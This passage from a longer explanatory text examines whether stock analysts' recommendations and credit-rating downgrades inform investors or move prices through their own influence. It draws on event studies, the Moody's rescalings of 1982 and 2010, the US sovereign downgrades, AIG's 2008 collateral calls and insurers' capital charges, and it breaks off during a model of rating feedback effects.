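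Most studies of the Dartboard column found that prices at least partly reversed, so the drift after analysts' recommendations is some evidence of skill. Womack concluded that analysts had some ability to pick stocks and to time their calls. But few of the recommendations coincided with public news or contained previously unavailable facts, so investors were mostly reacting to the analysts' judgement. That judgement may have been good, or investors may have traded on the analyst's reputation. Price changes over a three-day window can't distinguish between these explanations, and they can also reflect other events at the company.

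### Analysts' views on live television

Timing prices by the second removes most of these coincidences. In *Market efficiency in real time*, Busse and Green (2002) studied two regular CNBC segments, Morning Call and Midday Call, in which presenters reported analysts' views on individual shares while the market was open. They videotaped the segments from June to October 2000 and matched 322 reports with the trading records.

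Prices began to move within seconds of a share's first mention, and the number of trades doubled in the first minute. Prices fully reflected positive reports within one minute. Negative reports took about 15 minutes, perhaps because short selling is harder than buying.

Traders who bought within 15 seconds of a positive report on Midday Call made small but statistically significant profits. Alpha Architect's *Market Efficiency in Real-Time* (2011), a commentary by an asset management firm, puts the gain at about 0.4% for somebody who bought at the second of the mention and sold 25 seconds later. Trading costs might reduce that to 0.2% or 0.3%, and hardly anyone could have acted so quickly. Puckett (2004) found signs that certain institutions receive tips about an analyst's report shortly before its release, so some large investors may not have needed to.

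The broadcasts almost certainly triggered these trades, because company news would rarely arrive in the same few seconds. But we can't tell from the speed of a price move why people traded.

### Do analysts follow the news?

Most recommendations are not announced on television at a known time. For these, Altinkiliç and Hansen (2009) argued in *On the information role of stock recommendation revisions* that researchers had been crediting analysts with price moves caused by other news. In their data, analysts typically downgraded a share after bad news and upgraded it after good news, which Altinkiliç and Hansen called piggybacking.

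Suppose a company warns of falling sales at 10 a.m. and its shares drop from $50 to $46. An analyst downgrades the company at noon and the price stays at $46. A study based on daily prices would record an 8% fall on the day of the downgrade, although the downgrade had no effect.

Altinkiliç and Hansen measured the price change over about 30 minutes centred on each analyst revision. It averaged 0.03% for upgrades and −0.03% for downgrades. Most of the movement had come earlier in the day, and they concluded that revisions usually give investors no information. If they were right, revisions also had almost no price impact of their own, since investors barely reacted to them.

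The test depends on knowing when each revision came out. If the analyst in the example had published at 10 a.m. and caused the fall to $46, but a database recorded the time as noon, the study would again find no reaction at noon and an earlier drop that seemed to be a response to news.

### The wrong times in the database

Bradley, Clarke and colleagues (2012) found in *Are analysts' recommendations informative?* (published in the Journal of Finance in 2014) that I/B/E/S, a widely used database, often recorded recommendations later than they came out. They compared the database's times with those of three news services for recommendations on 537 companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange from 2002 to 2007. For 305 recommendations that the database placed within trading hours, a news service had carried the recommendation earlier, by 2.4 hours on average. About 61% of the 305 had come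 out while the market was closed.

| | Average return around the database time | Average return around the news service time |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrades | −0.07% | 1.83% |
| Downgrades | −0.09% | −2.10% |

When the times are corrected, the price reaction is larger than many shares' ordinary daily movement. The same recommendations seem to have no effect when the times are wrong, which seriously weakens the case that analysts have no effect.

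Bradley and colleagues describe the corrected figures as 30-minute returns, but the averages come from 236 price moves, and only about 120 of the corrected times fell within trading hours. So roughly half of the returns, or more, must run from one day's close to the next morning's opening, which leaves time for other news to affect the price. Company announcements probably explain only a little of the returns. All upgrades that the database placed overnight had an average return of 1.83%, or 1.72% without those that coincided with earnings or guidance (a company's own forecast of its results).

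The 305 cases are also a small part of the 3,993 daytime recommendations that Bradley and colleagues checked. They found only about 14% on the news services, and journalists presumably report the recommendations most likely to matter. For the rest, they measured the overnight return before each recommendation, which averaged 0.82% for upgrades and -0.84% for downgrades. They took this as a sign that these recommendations, too, had come out before the market opened.

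But piggybacking would produce the same pattern. If a company loses a lawsuit overnight and its shares open lower, an analyst who downgrades it at 10:30 will appear to have published late. The result held when Bradley and colleagues excluded days with earnings announcements or guidance. That weakens this explanation but doesn't eliminate it, because companies make other kinds of news.

*Do Analyst Stock Recommendations Piggyback on Recent Corporate News?* (2015) addressed the dispute by comparing revisions with a comprehensive record of company news. Only 27.9% of revisions pointed in the same direction as the events before them. Simple repetition of the news can't explain the others, but Rice Business, the magazine of one researcher's business school, pointed out that an analyst's new opinion can turn out to be mistaken. A price move that follows such an opinion is own price impact.

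### How many changes visibly move a share?

Timing errors of a few hours matter much less when price moves are measured over two days. *When are Analyst Recommendation Changes Influential?* (Loh and Stulz, 2010) used a two-day window for recommendations from 1994 to 2006 and excluded those issued close to company news. The table gives its averages for one-step downgrades, such as from buy to hold.

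| One-step downgrades included | Average two-day abnormal return |
|---|---|
| All | −3.55% |
| Without those near earnings announcements | −2.98% |
| Also without those near company guidance | −1.91% |
| Also without days on which several analysts issued recommendations | −1.56% |

These exclusions remove more than half of the apparent effect. Altinkiliç and Hansen were therefore right that company news inflates the usual estimates, but the remaining fall of 1.56% is still far more than the 0.03% they found. The last exclusion may remove too much, because analysts who change their ratings on the same day might be reacting to the first analyst rather than to the company.

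Most recommendations have little effect on prices, though averages can hide this. Loh and Stulz call a recommendation change influential if the abnormal return is in the same direction as the change and too large to be noise. The threshold over two days is 1.96 × √2 × σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the share's daily returns over about the previous three months, after removing movements it shares with the market. For a share with a σ of 2%, an upgrade must raise the price by more than 5.5% to count as influential.

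Only 11.7% of upgrades and downgrades passed this test. If returns followed a bell curve, 5% of ordinary two-day periods would cross the threshold in one direction or the other, but real share prices have more extreme days than that. Bradley and colleagues found unusual two-day returns 7.6% of the time in their own sample. If half of those had the right sign, chance would account for about 4%, so an analyst's change makes a visible move roughly three times as likely. This comparison is rough because the samples differ.

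A recommendation change can fail the test and still affect the price. If a share often moves 2% in a day, a 1% drop caused by a downgrade is hard to distinguish from ordinary movement, but the effect is detectable across thousands of downgrades. Anyone who scores a forecaster on many small calls could therefore be rewarding the forecaster's own effect on prices, even if it isn't visible on any single price chart.

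### Who moves prices

About a quarter of the analysts in Loh and Stulz's sample never made an influential change. Among those who had made at least one, about a fifth of all changes were influential. Loh and Stulz estimated how much each trait added to the average probability of 11.7%, with the other traits held constant:

| Trait of the analyst or recommendation | Added probability, percentage points |
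|---|---|
| Star analyst in *Institutional Investor* magazine's annual poll | 3.8 |
| Had made an influential change before, on any share | 2.9 |
| New rating further from other analysts' average than the old one | 2.7 |
| Earnings forecast issued at about the same time | 2.2 |

Analysts also had more influence on smaller companies and on those with fewer forecasts from other analysts. This resembles the pattern in magazine tips. Analysts' experience and the accuracy of their earnings forecasts added little to their influence.

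Loh and Stulz see the role of such traits as evidence of ability, but they also note that star status may measure how much attention the market pays to an analyst. Similarly, an analyst who has moved prices before may do so again because investors remember the last time. The small role of accuracy, the most direct measure of skill in the list, weakens the ability explanation.

An earlier study, *The Anatomy of the Performance of Buy and Sell Recommendations*, found that prices reacted more strongly to recommendations that came with new earnings forecasts. This extra reaction appeared permanent, which suggests that those recommendations conveyed information. Prices also reacted more to analysts who had a strong reputation or worked at large brokerages, but that extra reaction appeared temporary. This suggests that part of a star analyst's greater influence is price pressure from followers.

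### Countrywide and Citigroup, 2007

Loh and Stulz's main example of a visible price move is Countrywide Financial, a giant American mortgage lender. On August 15, 2007, Kenneth Bruce, an analyst at Merrill Lynch, downgraded the company and questioned whether it could cope with a worsening credit crunch. Its shares fell 13% that day.

A fall of that size would pass the test for almost any large company, and the Wall Street Journal attributed the sell-off to Bruce's report. The report's contribution is harder to determine, because investors already knew that credit was drying up, and other news about lending could have hurt the shares on the same day. Bruce may also have seen sooner than others how badly a lender that depended on borrowed money would suffer.

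His warning could also have made the danger worse. A mortgage lender depends on loans from other institutions, and some may hesitate to lend after a prominent analyst questions the lender's survival and its shares fall 13%. The same mechanism operates in Merton's parable of the bank, except that Countrywide's difficulties were real before anyone published a warning. If creditors did react this way, the downgrade lowered the company's value as well as its share price, and the price drop would not reverse.

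The fall in Citigroup's shares that autumn is better evidence that an analyst's identity affects how the market responds. Meredith Whitney of CIBC World Markets downgraded the bank on November 1, 2007. The shares fell 6.9%, and the chief executive quit two days later. Yet other analysts had downgraded Citigroup in the preceding weeks in reports with similar content. Loh and Stulz conclude that content alone doesn't make a recommendation influential.

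In a 2009 draft, Loh and Stulz suggested that influential upgrades and downgrades can set off a "paradigm shift". In their account, investors hold on to a simple story about a company while evidence against it accumulates, until one report persuades them to switch to another story. Such a report adds few facts, so the price moves when it does largely because of the report itself. The report may still correct the price by moving it closer to what the company is worth.

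### Why drift does not settle the matter

Womack found that prices kept falling after sell recommendations, whereas price pressure alone should lead to a reversal. On his averages, a $100 share would fall to about $95 when an analyst issues the recommendation and to about $87 six months later. The simplest explanation is that the share was worth less than $95 all along and investors were slow to accept it.

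Intraday prices also show no early reversal. Bradley, Clarke and colleagues (2016), in *The Information Content of Analysts' Recommendations Revisited*, looked at recommendations that coincided with a jump, a 15-minute return far outside the share's recent range. These upgrades raised the price by 3.32% within the 15 minutes, and the downgrades lowered it by 3.64%. Over the next two and a half hours, prices rose another 0.18% after upgrades and fell another 0.44% after downgrades. Traders probably couldn't have profited from such small moves after costs. A few hours is too short to rule out price pressure, because the Dartboard picks took days or weeks to lose their gains.

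Womack's six months are long enough, but a slow decline can have other causes, such as more people following the first analyst. Loh and Stulz found that other analysts issued new recommendations sooner after an influential change than after an ordinary one. The number of earnings forecasts for the company rose by about 7% over three months, and daily trading rose by about 15%. Some of those analysts may have been responding to the first one rather than to the company. If each new report brings in more sellers, a price can keep falling without any new facts.

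Analysts may also choose shares that were already rising or falling. Altinkiliç and Hansen found that revisions tend to follow long-term price trends. If a trend continues after a downgrade, an event study may count the continuation as drift even though it would have happened anyway. As with the Dartboard picks, a small daily error in the estimate of a share's normal return could also account for most of the six-month drift after sell recommendations.

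*Stock Price Forecast Accuracy and Recommendation Profitability of Financial Magazines* (Tiberius and Lisiecki, 2019) cites Womack among the studies in which buy recommendations raise prices and so become self-fulfilling. His results don't establish this, because a price could also rise and stay up after a recommendation if the analyst was simply correct. The drift after recommendations makes purely temporary price pressure unlikely as the main cause, but it doesn't show how much of the lasting change came from the analyst's insight.

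A cleaner test would compare recommendations of equal quality, some published and others withheld at random. Brokerages have little reason to run it, since their clients pay for the recommendations.

### Analysts' influence since investors began using AI

If slow reading causes drift, AI tools that read company news in seconds should reduce it. Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023, updated October 2025) tested this with news headlines. They asked GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to judge headlines that had appeared after its training data ended. Its scores predicted both the first price reaction and the later drift, especially for small companies and bad news. Prices also took longer to absorb bad news in the studies by Womack and by Busse and Green. The profits from trading on GPT-4's scores declined as more people used language models, which suggests that prices had begun to absorb the news faster.

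Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023 was a natural experiment in the opposite direction. *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025) found that analysts' forecasts became less accurate under the ban, and that investors reacted more strongly to earnings announcements. The gap between the prices at which investors could buy and sell shares also widened. One explanation is that prices contained less information before each announcement, so the announcement was more of a surprise.

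Neither study measured reactions to upgrades and downgrades. Their results suggest that an analyst who mainly interprets public facts now has less to add, because many investors can get a competent interpretation immediately. That would shrink the part of the price reaction that comes from information, but not necessarily the part that comes from reputation. AI models that repeat analysts' ratings could also bring a recommendation to people who would never have read the report.

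## Credit-rating downgrades: do they tell investors anything new?

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay its debts and publish the estimate as a letter grade. A bond is worth less when default is more likely, so investors can take a downgrade as a warning that the bond is overpriced, even though a rating is not a price forecast. Researchers can test the effect of ratings better than that of stock tips, because agencies have occasionally changed thousands of grades at once for reasons unrelated to the borrowers.

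### The rating scale

The three largest agencies are Moody's, S&P and Fitch. Their main grades, from safest to riskiest, are:

| | S&P and Fitch | Moody's |
|---|---|---|
| Investment grade | AAA, AA, A, BBB | Aaa, Aa, A, Baa |
| Speculative grade | BB, B, CCC, CC, C | Ba, B, Caa, Ca, C |

Most of these grades have three steps, called notches. S&P and Fitch mark them with plus and minus signs, and Moody's uses the numbers 1 to 3, so it considers an A1 bond slightly safer than an A2 bond. The lowest investment grade is BBB− at S&P and Fitch and Baa3 at Moody's. Anything lower is speculative grade, or junk, which many funds are not allowed to hold. An agency often announces that a rating is under review before changing it.

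Investors usually compare bonds by yield, the annual return that a buyer at today's price will earn if the borrower pays in full. The yield therefore rises when the price falls. A ten-year bond that pays $5 a year and $100 at the end yields 5% at a price of $100 and 5.2% at about $98.50. Traders measure small changes in yield in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point, so a rise from 5% to 5.2% is 20 basis points.

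### How bonds and shares react

*The Effect of Bond Rating Agency Announcements on Bond and Stock Prices* (Hand, Holthausen and Leftwich, 1992) measured daily bond returns around announcements by Moody's and S&P. Bond prices reacted to both downgrades and upgrades. A reaction to additions to S&P's watch list also appeared once the researchers separated surprises from listings that investors probably expected. The results weakened when the researchers excluded announcements that coincided with other news, so some of the apparent effect came from that news, as with stock analysts.

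Shares reacted less evenly. *Bankruptcy Probability Changes and the Differential Informativeness of Bond Upgrades and Downgrades* cites three studies, including the one by Hand and his co-authors, in which share prices fell after downgrades but did not respond to upgrades. Companies tend to publicise good news themselves, so an upgrade may come too late to surprise anyone. Agencies may also look harder for bad news, since people blame them more for missing a default than for missing a recovery. Another possible explanation is that rules force some investors to sell after a downgrade but none to buy after an upgrade. These rules mostly concern bonds, however, so they don't explain the fall in share prices very well.

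The first warning of a downgrade seems to matter most. Followill and Martell found in *Bond Review and Rating Change Announcements* that share prices fell significantly when an agency announced a review for a possible downgrade, but hardly moved when the downgrade followed. Newspaper reports of the agencies' press releases had little effect either. Investors therefore seem fairly good at disregarding old news about ratings.

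Investors don't entirely ignore rating announcements that repeat earlier ones. In *The price impact of rating announcements*, Micu, Remolona and Wooldridge studied shares and credit default swaps, which are contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. Reviews for a downgrade had the largest effect, but actual rating changes also moved prices. So did announcements that followed a similar one from another agency. The later agency might have had its own information, or its agreement might have made investors more confident in the first opinion.

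Evidence over longer periods suggests that investors give downgrades too little attention. *The Long‐Run Stock Returns Following Bond Ratings Changes* (Dichev and Piotroski, 2001) covers almost all of Moody's rating changes from 1970 to 1997. Shares had abnormal returns of about −10% to −14% in the year after a downgrade, and the returns were lowest for small companies with poor credit. Returns after upgrades showed no reliable effect.

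Dichev and Piotroski found that a large part of the losses came when the companies announced their earnings. A small daily error in the expected return could add up to a result of this size over a year, but it would spread the losses evenly. The timing therefore suggests that the downgrades contained information investors had been slow to accept, although some of the companies may have earned less because the downgrade had made borrowing more expensive.

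### Moody's finer grades, 1982

An ordinary downgrade usually follows some trouble at the company, so researchers have looked for rating changes that were not prompted by any. One came in April 1982, when Moody's began adding numbers to its grades, so that a company rated A became A1, A2 or A3. Moody's changed all the ratings at once and without notice, and no change in the companies' finances had prompted it.

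Kliger and Sarig (2000), in *The Information Value of Bond Ratings*, compared bonds' new grades with the grades investors would have expected. A better grade than expected raised the value of a company's debt and lowered the value of its shares, and a worse one did the reverse. The total value of the company did not change.

A good rating can hurt shareholders by showing that a company is safer than investors thought. Suppose a company owes $80 and is equally likely to be worth $150 or $50. The lenders will get $80 or $50, and the shareholders will get the remaining $70 or nothing. Ignoring interest, the debt is worth $65 and the shares $35. If investors now learn that the company is safer and is equally likely to be worth $120 or $80, the lenders are sure to get their $80, while the shareholders get $40 or nothing. The debt is now worth $80 and the shares $20. The company is still worth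 $100 on average, but $15 of that value has moved from the shareholders to the lenders.

Option prices fit the same explanation. An option, the right to buy or sell a share at a fixed price, costs more when traders expect the share price to fluctuate more. Kliger and Sarig found that the fluctuations implied by option prices fell after better-than-expected grades and rose after worse ones. Investors had evidently changed their minds about how risky the companies were.

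Bernstein, Frydman and Hilt (2024), in *The Value of Ratings*, argue that studies of this kind can't separate information from the effect of rules. A company that moves from A2 to A3 is closer to junk, so investors who may have to sell its bonds if it gets there will pay less for them today. This is a fair objection to the bond results, but it applies less to the others, because a rule that makes a bond more attractive gives nobody a reason to sell the company's shares or to expect them to fluctuate less.

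The 1982 evidence therefore favours the information route, at least in that investors treated the grades as information. Moody's analysts may have known things about the companies that investors didn't. But a mistaken grade from a trusted agency would have moved prices the same way on the day.

### Before the rules existed, 1909

To exclude the effect of rules that refer to ratings, Bernstein and his co-authors studied the first bond ratings, which John Moody published in April 1909, when no regulation or investment rule referred to ratings. Moody's book graded most of the railroad bonds listed on the New York Stock Exchange. The researchers counted a grade as a bad surprise if it was worse than the bond's yield implied, and compared these bonds with others that received the same grade without a surprise. Yields on the first group rose by 14 to 26 basis points relative to the second, or about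 3% to 5% of the average yield.

Regulation can't have caused this, and new information probably didn't either. Bernstein and colleagues could largely reproduce Moody's grades from accounts that several publishers had already printed. Moody had sold much of the same data himself, and had written a guide to judging credit risk. They conclude that simple letter grades helped less expert investors use information that was public but hard to digest. As evidence, they found that the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed for rated bonds, as happens when dealers worry less about trading with somebody better informed. Unexpectedly low grades also had little effect on railroads with prominent bankers on their boards, whose reputation already reassured investors.

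A few months after Moody's book came out, newspapers began to print tables of bonds with the same grade but different yields, and to recommend trades based on the differences. Investors who followed this advice would have brought the yields closer together even where Moody had graded a bond wrongly. Because the grades revealed almost no new facts, most of the rise in yields came from the grades' own effect on prices, even if that effect made prices more accurate.

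### New grades for the same towns, 2010

Moody's used to grade American states, cities and school districts on a separate municipal scale, based on how likely they were to need a rescue from a higher level of government. Its global scale, for companies and countries, measured expected losses. Local governments rarely default, so many had a lower grade than a company with the same expected losses.

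Over four weeks in April and May 2010, Moody's moved its municipal ratings to the global scale, raising some grades by up to three notches and leaving others unchanged. Cunha, Ferreira and Silva (2018), in *Can Credit Rating Agencies Affect Election Outcomes?*, put the total at 69,657 bonds worth $2.2 trillion. Moody's said the change did "not reflect an improvement in credit quality".

In a 2015 draft of *The Economic Effects of Public Financing*, Adelino, Cunha and Ferreira compared local governments that Moody's had upgraded with others that it had not. S&P did not change its scale, so its ratings provided a check on whether the upgraded governments had become safer.

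| Outcome after the change of scale | Upgraded places compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Moody's rating | 0.51 notches higher |
| S&P rating | no significant difference |
| Yield on new bonds | about 10 basis points lower |
| Size of each new bond issue | about 11% larger |
| Local government employment | about 6% higher |
| Private employment | about 3% higher |
| Total wages and salaries | about 10% higher |

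A yield 10 basis points lower saves a town $4,500 a year on the average bond issue of $4.5 million. For whole counties, yields fell by an estimated 32 to 42 basis points, and the total value of new bonds rose by 22%. The figures for jobs and wages are also for counties, and give the difference between a county where Moody's upgraded every local issuer and one where it upgraded none.

The full increase in wages is hard to believe. If employment rose by 3% to 6%, average pay would also have had to rise by at least 4% relative to other counties in about a year. Employment and wages had followed similar trends in both groups for the previous two years, so an existing difference probably doesn't explain the increase. But Fitch also moved its municipal ratings to a global scale that spring, and the estimates may include some of the effect of that change. In the published version (2017), Adelino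 and colleagues estimate that each extra dollar of local spending raised local income by $1.90, and that each extra job cost $20,000 a year.

Rules based on ratings explain little of the fall in yields. Only 56 of the bonds had been junk beforehand, so hardly any moved up to investment grade. Households, which aren't subject to those rules, owned half of all municipal bonds. Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Israelsen (2018), in *Credit Ratings and the Cost of Municipal Financing*, conclude from the same event that ratings matter to investors apart from any regulation. According to Houben's digest of the study (2019), the upgraded bonds had positive abnormal returns, and the effects were strongest after large upgrades and where investors had little other information.

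*Are investors fixated on credit ratings?* argues that this price reaction shows investors' fixation on the letter itself, rather than the value of ratings as information. Moody's had discussed the purpose of the change as early as 2002 and had published the method for converting the grades before applying it, so investors could have worked out the new grade for most bonds in advance.

The objection is convincing about the cause of the reaction, but fixated investors can still move a price in the right direction. Anyone who compared a town's A grade with a company's A grade would have overestimated the town's risk, and the new scale corrected that mistake. But investors learned nothing new about any particular town from the upgrades, so most of the fall in yields looks like own price impact. That fall let local governments borrow at lower interest rates to fund their spending. More jobs and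 income make a town better able to repay its debts, although the extra borrowing makes repayment harder.

The new ratings also influenced people who were not trading bonds. Cunha, Ferreira and Silva (2022) found in *Do Credit Rating Agencies Influence Elections?* that incumbent parties won a larger share of the vote after the upgrades, partly because voters thought better of the politicians in office. In their 2018 draft, the effect was stronger in states where Google searches for "credit rating" had surged. Local officials may have relied on the ratings too. *The Effect of Credit Ratings on Disclosure* found that upgraded municipalities published less information afterwards, which left investors with fewer facts to check the ratings against.

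### Three downgrades of the United States

A rating agency might have private information about a company or a small town, but not about the United States, whose budget, debts and political disputes are public. All three major agencies have cut the country's top rating by one notch: S&P on August 5, 2011, Fitch on August 1, 2023, and Moody's on May 16, 2025. Each cut came after the stock market closed, so the table shows the next trading day.

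| Agency | Change in the S&P 500 | Ten-year Treasury yield, before and after | Other news |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P, 2011 | −6.7% | 2.58% to 2.40% | Euro-area debt crisis, fear of a recession |
| Fitch, 2023 | −1.4% | 4.05% to 4.08% | Larger government bond sales, strong hiring figures |
| Moody's, 2025 | +0.1% | 4.43% to 4.46% | Progress in Congress of a large tax-cut bill |

S&P's 2011 downgrade of the United States is the only one with a dramatic price move. Investors bought Treasury bonds after it, and yields fell. If they had concluded that the government was more likely to default, they would have sold the bonds. S&P also had no special insight into the figures. Before the announcement, the Treasury pointed out that the agency had overstated future debt by about $2 trillion, and S&P corrected the error but still downgraded the country.

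The fall in shares is harder to interpret. The downgrade may have frightened investors about the economy or about Congress, which had nearly failed to raise the legal limit on government debt. But the S&P 500 had already dropped 4.8% the day before the downgrade, as the crisis in Europe spread. It rose 4.7% the following Tuesday, when the Federal Reserve said it would probably keep interest rates near zero until at least mid-2013. Because the whole market moved, an event study has no obvious benchmark to subtract.

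In 2023 and 2025 the yield rose by three basis points, no more than it moves on many ordinary days. Other news could easily account for the rise. On the morning after Fitch's downgrade, the Treasury announced larger bond sales, which tend to push yields up. Investors also had plenty of warning in 2025, because Moody's had given the rating a negative outlook in November 2023 and was the last of the three agencies to downgrade.

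The contrast with 2010 fits what Cornaggia and colleagues found about places with little other information. Few people study a school district's accounts, so investors may rely heavily on its rating. Thousands of professionals study the American budget, and an agency's opinion gives them little reason to change their minds. Many funds' rules also permit Treasury bonds by name rather than by rating, so a downgrade forces few sales. Three downgrades amid so much other news can't rule out an effect on yields, but they show no sign of a large one.

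More recently, S&P affirmed its AA+ rating for the US on June 26, 2026, citing the economy's resilience and solid tax and tariff revenue (Reuters, *S&P affirms ‘AA+’ credit rating for US, cites economic resilience*, 2026). Fitch affirmed its rating on August 13, according to the release reprinted in *Fitch issues new statement and outlook on U.S. credit rating* (Mark, 2026).

Even a downgrade that raised Treasury yields would be unlikely to force the United States into default, because the government borrows in dollars, which its central bank can create. The euro-area governments that agencies downgraded in 2011 could not create euros to pay their debts.

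## AIG, September 2008: downgrades that trigger payments and forced sales

Some companies have signed contracts that make them owe more as soon as a rating agency downgrades them, and a company can't create the dollars it owes. American International Group (AIG) is the best-known example. The insurer had more than $1 trillion in assets in September 2008 but still came within days of running out of cash.

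### What AIG had promised

AIG Financial Products, a subsidiary of AIG, sold credit default swaps to banks. In return for a regular fee, AIG promised to cover the loss if a bond's issuer failed to pay. At the peak in 2007, AIG had sold swaps on $527 billion of debt. The most damaging swaps covered about $78 billion of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are bonds backed by pools of other debts. These pools included many risky American mortgages.

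The contracts also protected the banks in case AIG couldn't pay. If the market price of a CDO fell far enough, AIG had to hand over cash as collateral. The amount depended on the CDO's price and rating and on AIG's rating. For example, a contract might insure a CDO worth $100 million and let AIG ignore the first $10 million of any fall while AIG is rated AA. If the price drops to $70 million, AIG owes $20 million in collateral. If an agency then downgrades AIG to A and the contract withdraws the allowance, AIG owes another $10 million immediately, although the CDO's price hasn't changed.

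Joseph Cassano, who ran the subsidiary, told investors in August 2007 that he could hardly imagine losing a single dollar on the swaps. Even a year later, few of the insured bonds had failed to pay. At a congressional hearing in March 2009, AIG's federal supervisor, Scott Polakoff, testified that the CDOs had caused no realised credit losses and that the danger came from the collateral calls, according to live notes by the blog emptywheel (2009).

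### From the warning to the rescue

AIG had posted $16.5 billion in collateral by August 6, 2008, according to a timeline by the news organisation ProPublica. That month, an analyst at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York listed the rating clauses among six concerns about the company. *September 2008*, a chapter of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's official report on the crisis, describes what happened next.

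On Friday, September 12, S&P and Moody's warned that they might downgrade AIG. The company had about $9 billion in cash. Its insurance subsidiaries held most of its other liquid assets, and their regulators restricted the parent company's access to those assets. Some lenders were already refusing to renew AIG's short-term loans.

Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, filed for bankruptcy early on Monday, September 15, and a group of banks that the Fed had hoped would lend to AIG decided not to. That afternoon S&P cut AIG's rating by three notches, from AA− to A−, and Moody's and Fitch cut theirs by two. ProPublica puts the extra collateral due after the downgrade at $14.5 billion, more than all the cash AIG had on Friday. On Tuesday, the Federal Reserve pledged to lend the company $85 billion.

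S&P downgraded AIG partly because of its "reduced flexibility in meeting additional collateral needs". The downgrade increased those needs by billions of dollars, which made AIG more likely to fail and so made a low rating easier to justify. Without outside money, the next downgrade would have increased the payments again. S&P's witness at the 2009 hearing testified that AIG's rating would have been six notches lower without government support. Six notches below A− is BB−, a junk rating, so the A− was correct only because of the rescue.

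AIG's collapse had other causes besides the downgrades. AIG had lent out bonds and invested the cash it received for them in mortgage securities, and between September 12 and 30 the borrowers demanded about $24 billion back. On the Friday before the downgrades, AIG's treasurer told the New York Fed that the company would run out of money within days, though a downgrade already looked likely by then. The fall in mortgage securities also reflected real losses as well as panic, since some of AIG's later paid back less than their full value. The downgrades probably brought forward a failure that was already close and made it more expensive to prevent.

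According to Insurance Journal's *What the Financial Crisis Commission Concluded About AIG’s Failure* (2011), the Commission also said that if regulators had treated the swaps as insurance, AIG would have had to hold capital against them and could not have signed contracts that required collateral. A downgrade would still have hurt AIG's reputation, but it would not have triggered immediate collateral calls on the swaps.

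### Rating thresholds in rules

AIG chose to sign contracts with rating thresholds, but banks, insurers and funds face similar thresholds in the rules they must follow. These rules can produce cliff effects even when a borrower has signed no such contracts.

Regulators require banks to hold capital, which is shareholders' money that can absorb losses. Under the standard method in the international Basel II rules of 2004, a bank needed at least $4 of capital for each $100 it lent to a company rated A, and $8 if the rating was BBB. A one-notch downgrade from A− to BBB+ therefore doubled the requirement. Many funds may not hold junk bonds, so the important threshold for them is between BBB− and BB+.

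The European Central Bank (ECB) lends to commercial banks against collateral, and for most bonds it requires a rating of at least BBB− from one of the agencies it recognises. Until October 2008 the minimum was A−. The ECB also lends less against a BBB bond than against a similar bond rated A. If a bond loses its last investment-grade rating, banks normally can no longer use it to borrow from the ECB. This gives them a reason to sell it, which lowers its price and raises the cost of new borrowing for the issuer.

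The ECB has waived its minimum rating for collateral when enforcing it looked dangerous. In May 2010 it stopped applying the minimum to Greek government bonds. In April 2020, early in the Covid pandemic, it agreed to keep accepting bonds that had just lost their investment grade, as long as their rating stayed at BB or above. These waivers prevented a cliff effect but left the ECB with the riskier collateral that the minimum was meant to keep out.

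### One bond crosses the investment-grade line

The effect of a threshold is easiest to calculate for American life insurers, which own roughly 30% of US corporate bonds. State regulators supervise them and coordinate their rules through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). For each bond, an insurer must hold capital equal to a percentage of the bond's value, called the capital charge. The NAIC's *Risk-Based Capital Forecasting and Instructions* (2022) explains that the charges were derived from simulated bond defaults over ten years. The NAIC aimed for enough capital to cover a whole portfolio's losses in 96% of the simulations.

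*Giving Life to Private (Rated) Credit* (Gschossmann, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that before 2021 the charge was 1.26% for all BBB grades and 4.46% for all BB grades. The NAIC then replaced its six categories with twenty, and the new charges are 2.168% for BBB− and 3.151% for BB+. The table applies both sets to a $10 million bond, ignoring tax and diversification.

| Rating | Capital required before 2021 | Capital required since 2021 |
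|---|---|---|
| BBB− | $126,000 | $217,000 |
| BB+ | $446,000 | $315,000 |
| Increase after the downgrade | $320,000 | $98,000 |

Under the old charges, an insurer with plenty of spare capital could keep the bond after the downgrade, but one with none had to raise money or sell something. Life insurers normally value such a bond at what they paid for it, not at its market price, so selling at a loss reduces their capital too. If the insurer paid $10 million and sells for $9.7 million, it loses $300,000 but no longer needs the $446,000, which leaves it with $146,000 more spare capital than if it had kept the bond.

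On these figures, a sale improves the insurer's capital position at any discount up to 4.46%. If the insurer wants to hold twice the minimum capital, the limit rises to 8.92%. An insurer can therefore have good reason to sell a bond for less than it thinks the bond is worth.

### Do forced sales move prices?

In *Regulatory pressure and fire sales in the corporate bond market*, Ellul, Jotikasthira and Lundblad (2011) used records of insurers' trades to show that insurers closer to their regulatory limits were more likely to sell bonds after a downgrade. The bonds most exposed to such sales fell in price and later recovered.

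The recovery is evidence that the downgrade itself pushed the price down. An agency scored on a bond's price soon after a downgrade could therefore get credit for a drop caused by sales that its own announcement had forced. Insurance companies hold more than a third of all investment-grade corporate bonds, so when many of them have to sell at once, they can't easily sell to each other. This may be why the price effects in a 2009 draft of the study appeared larger when the insurance industry was in trouble. But in another draft from that year, which used trades from 2001 to 2005, many bonds did not show a strong effect.

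The effects of a later rule change support the view that capital charges cause some of these sales. After the financial crisis, regulators stopped using agencies' ratings to set insurers' charges on mortgage bonds. Becker and co-authors (2022), as summarised by Gschossmann and colleagues, found that insurers then kept more of their downgraded mortgage bonds. The increase was greatest among the insurers with the least spare capital, which is what we would expect if the old charges had been forcing them to sell.

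### When two different ratings are both accurate

If a rating affects whether a company survives, an agency can't simply measure the company's risk and publish the result. *Feedback effects of credit ratings* (Manso, 2013) models an agency that tries only to be accurate and a company whose interest payments rise when its rating falls. The owners can stop paying once the debt costs them more than the company is worth to them, and higher interest makes them reach that point sooner.

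In a simplified example, a company owes $1 billion. The agency rates a company A if its chance of default is at most 3%, BBB if it is 3% to 8%, and BB if it is 8% to 20%.

| Published rating | Yearly interest | Chance of default | Chance of default after slightly bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $50 million | 2% | 4% |
| BBB | $65 million | 9% | 11% |
| BB | $80 million | 15% | 17% |

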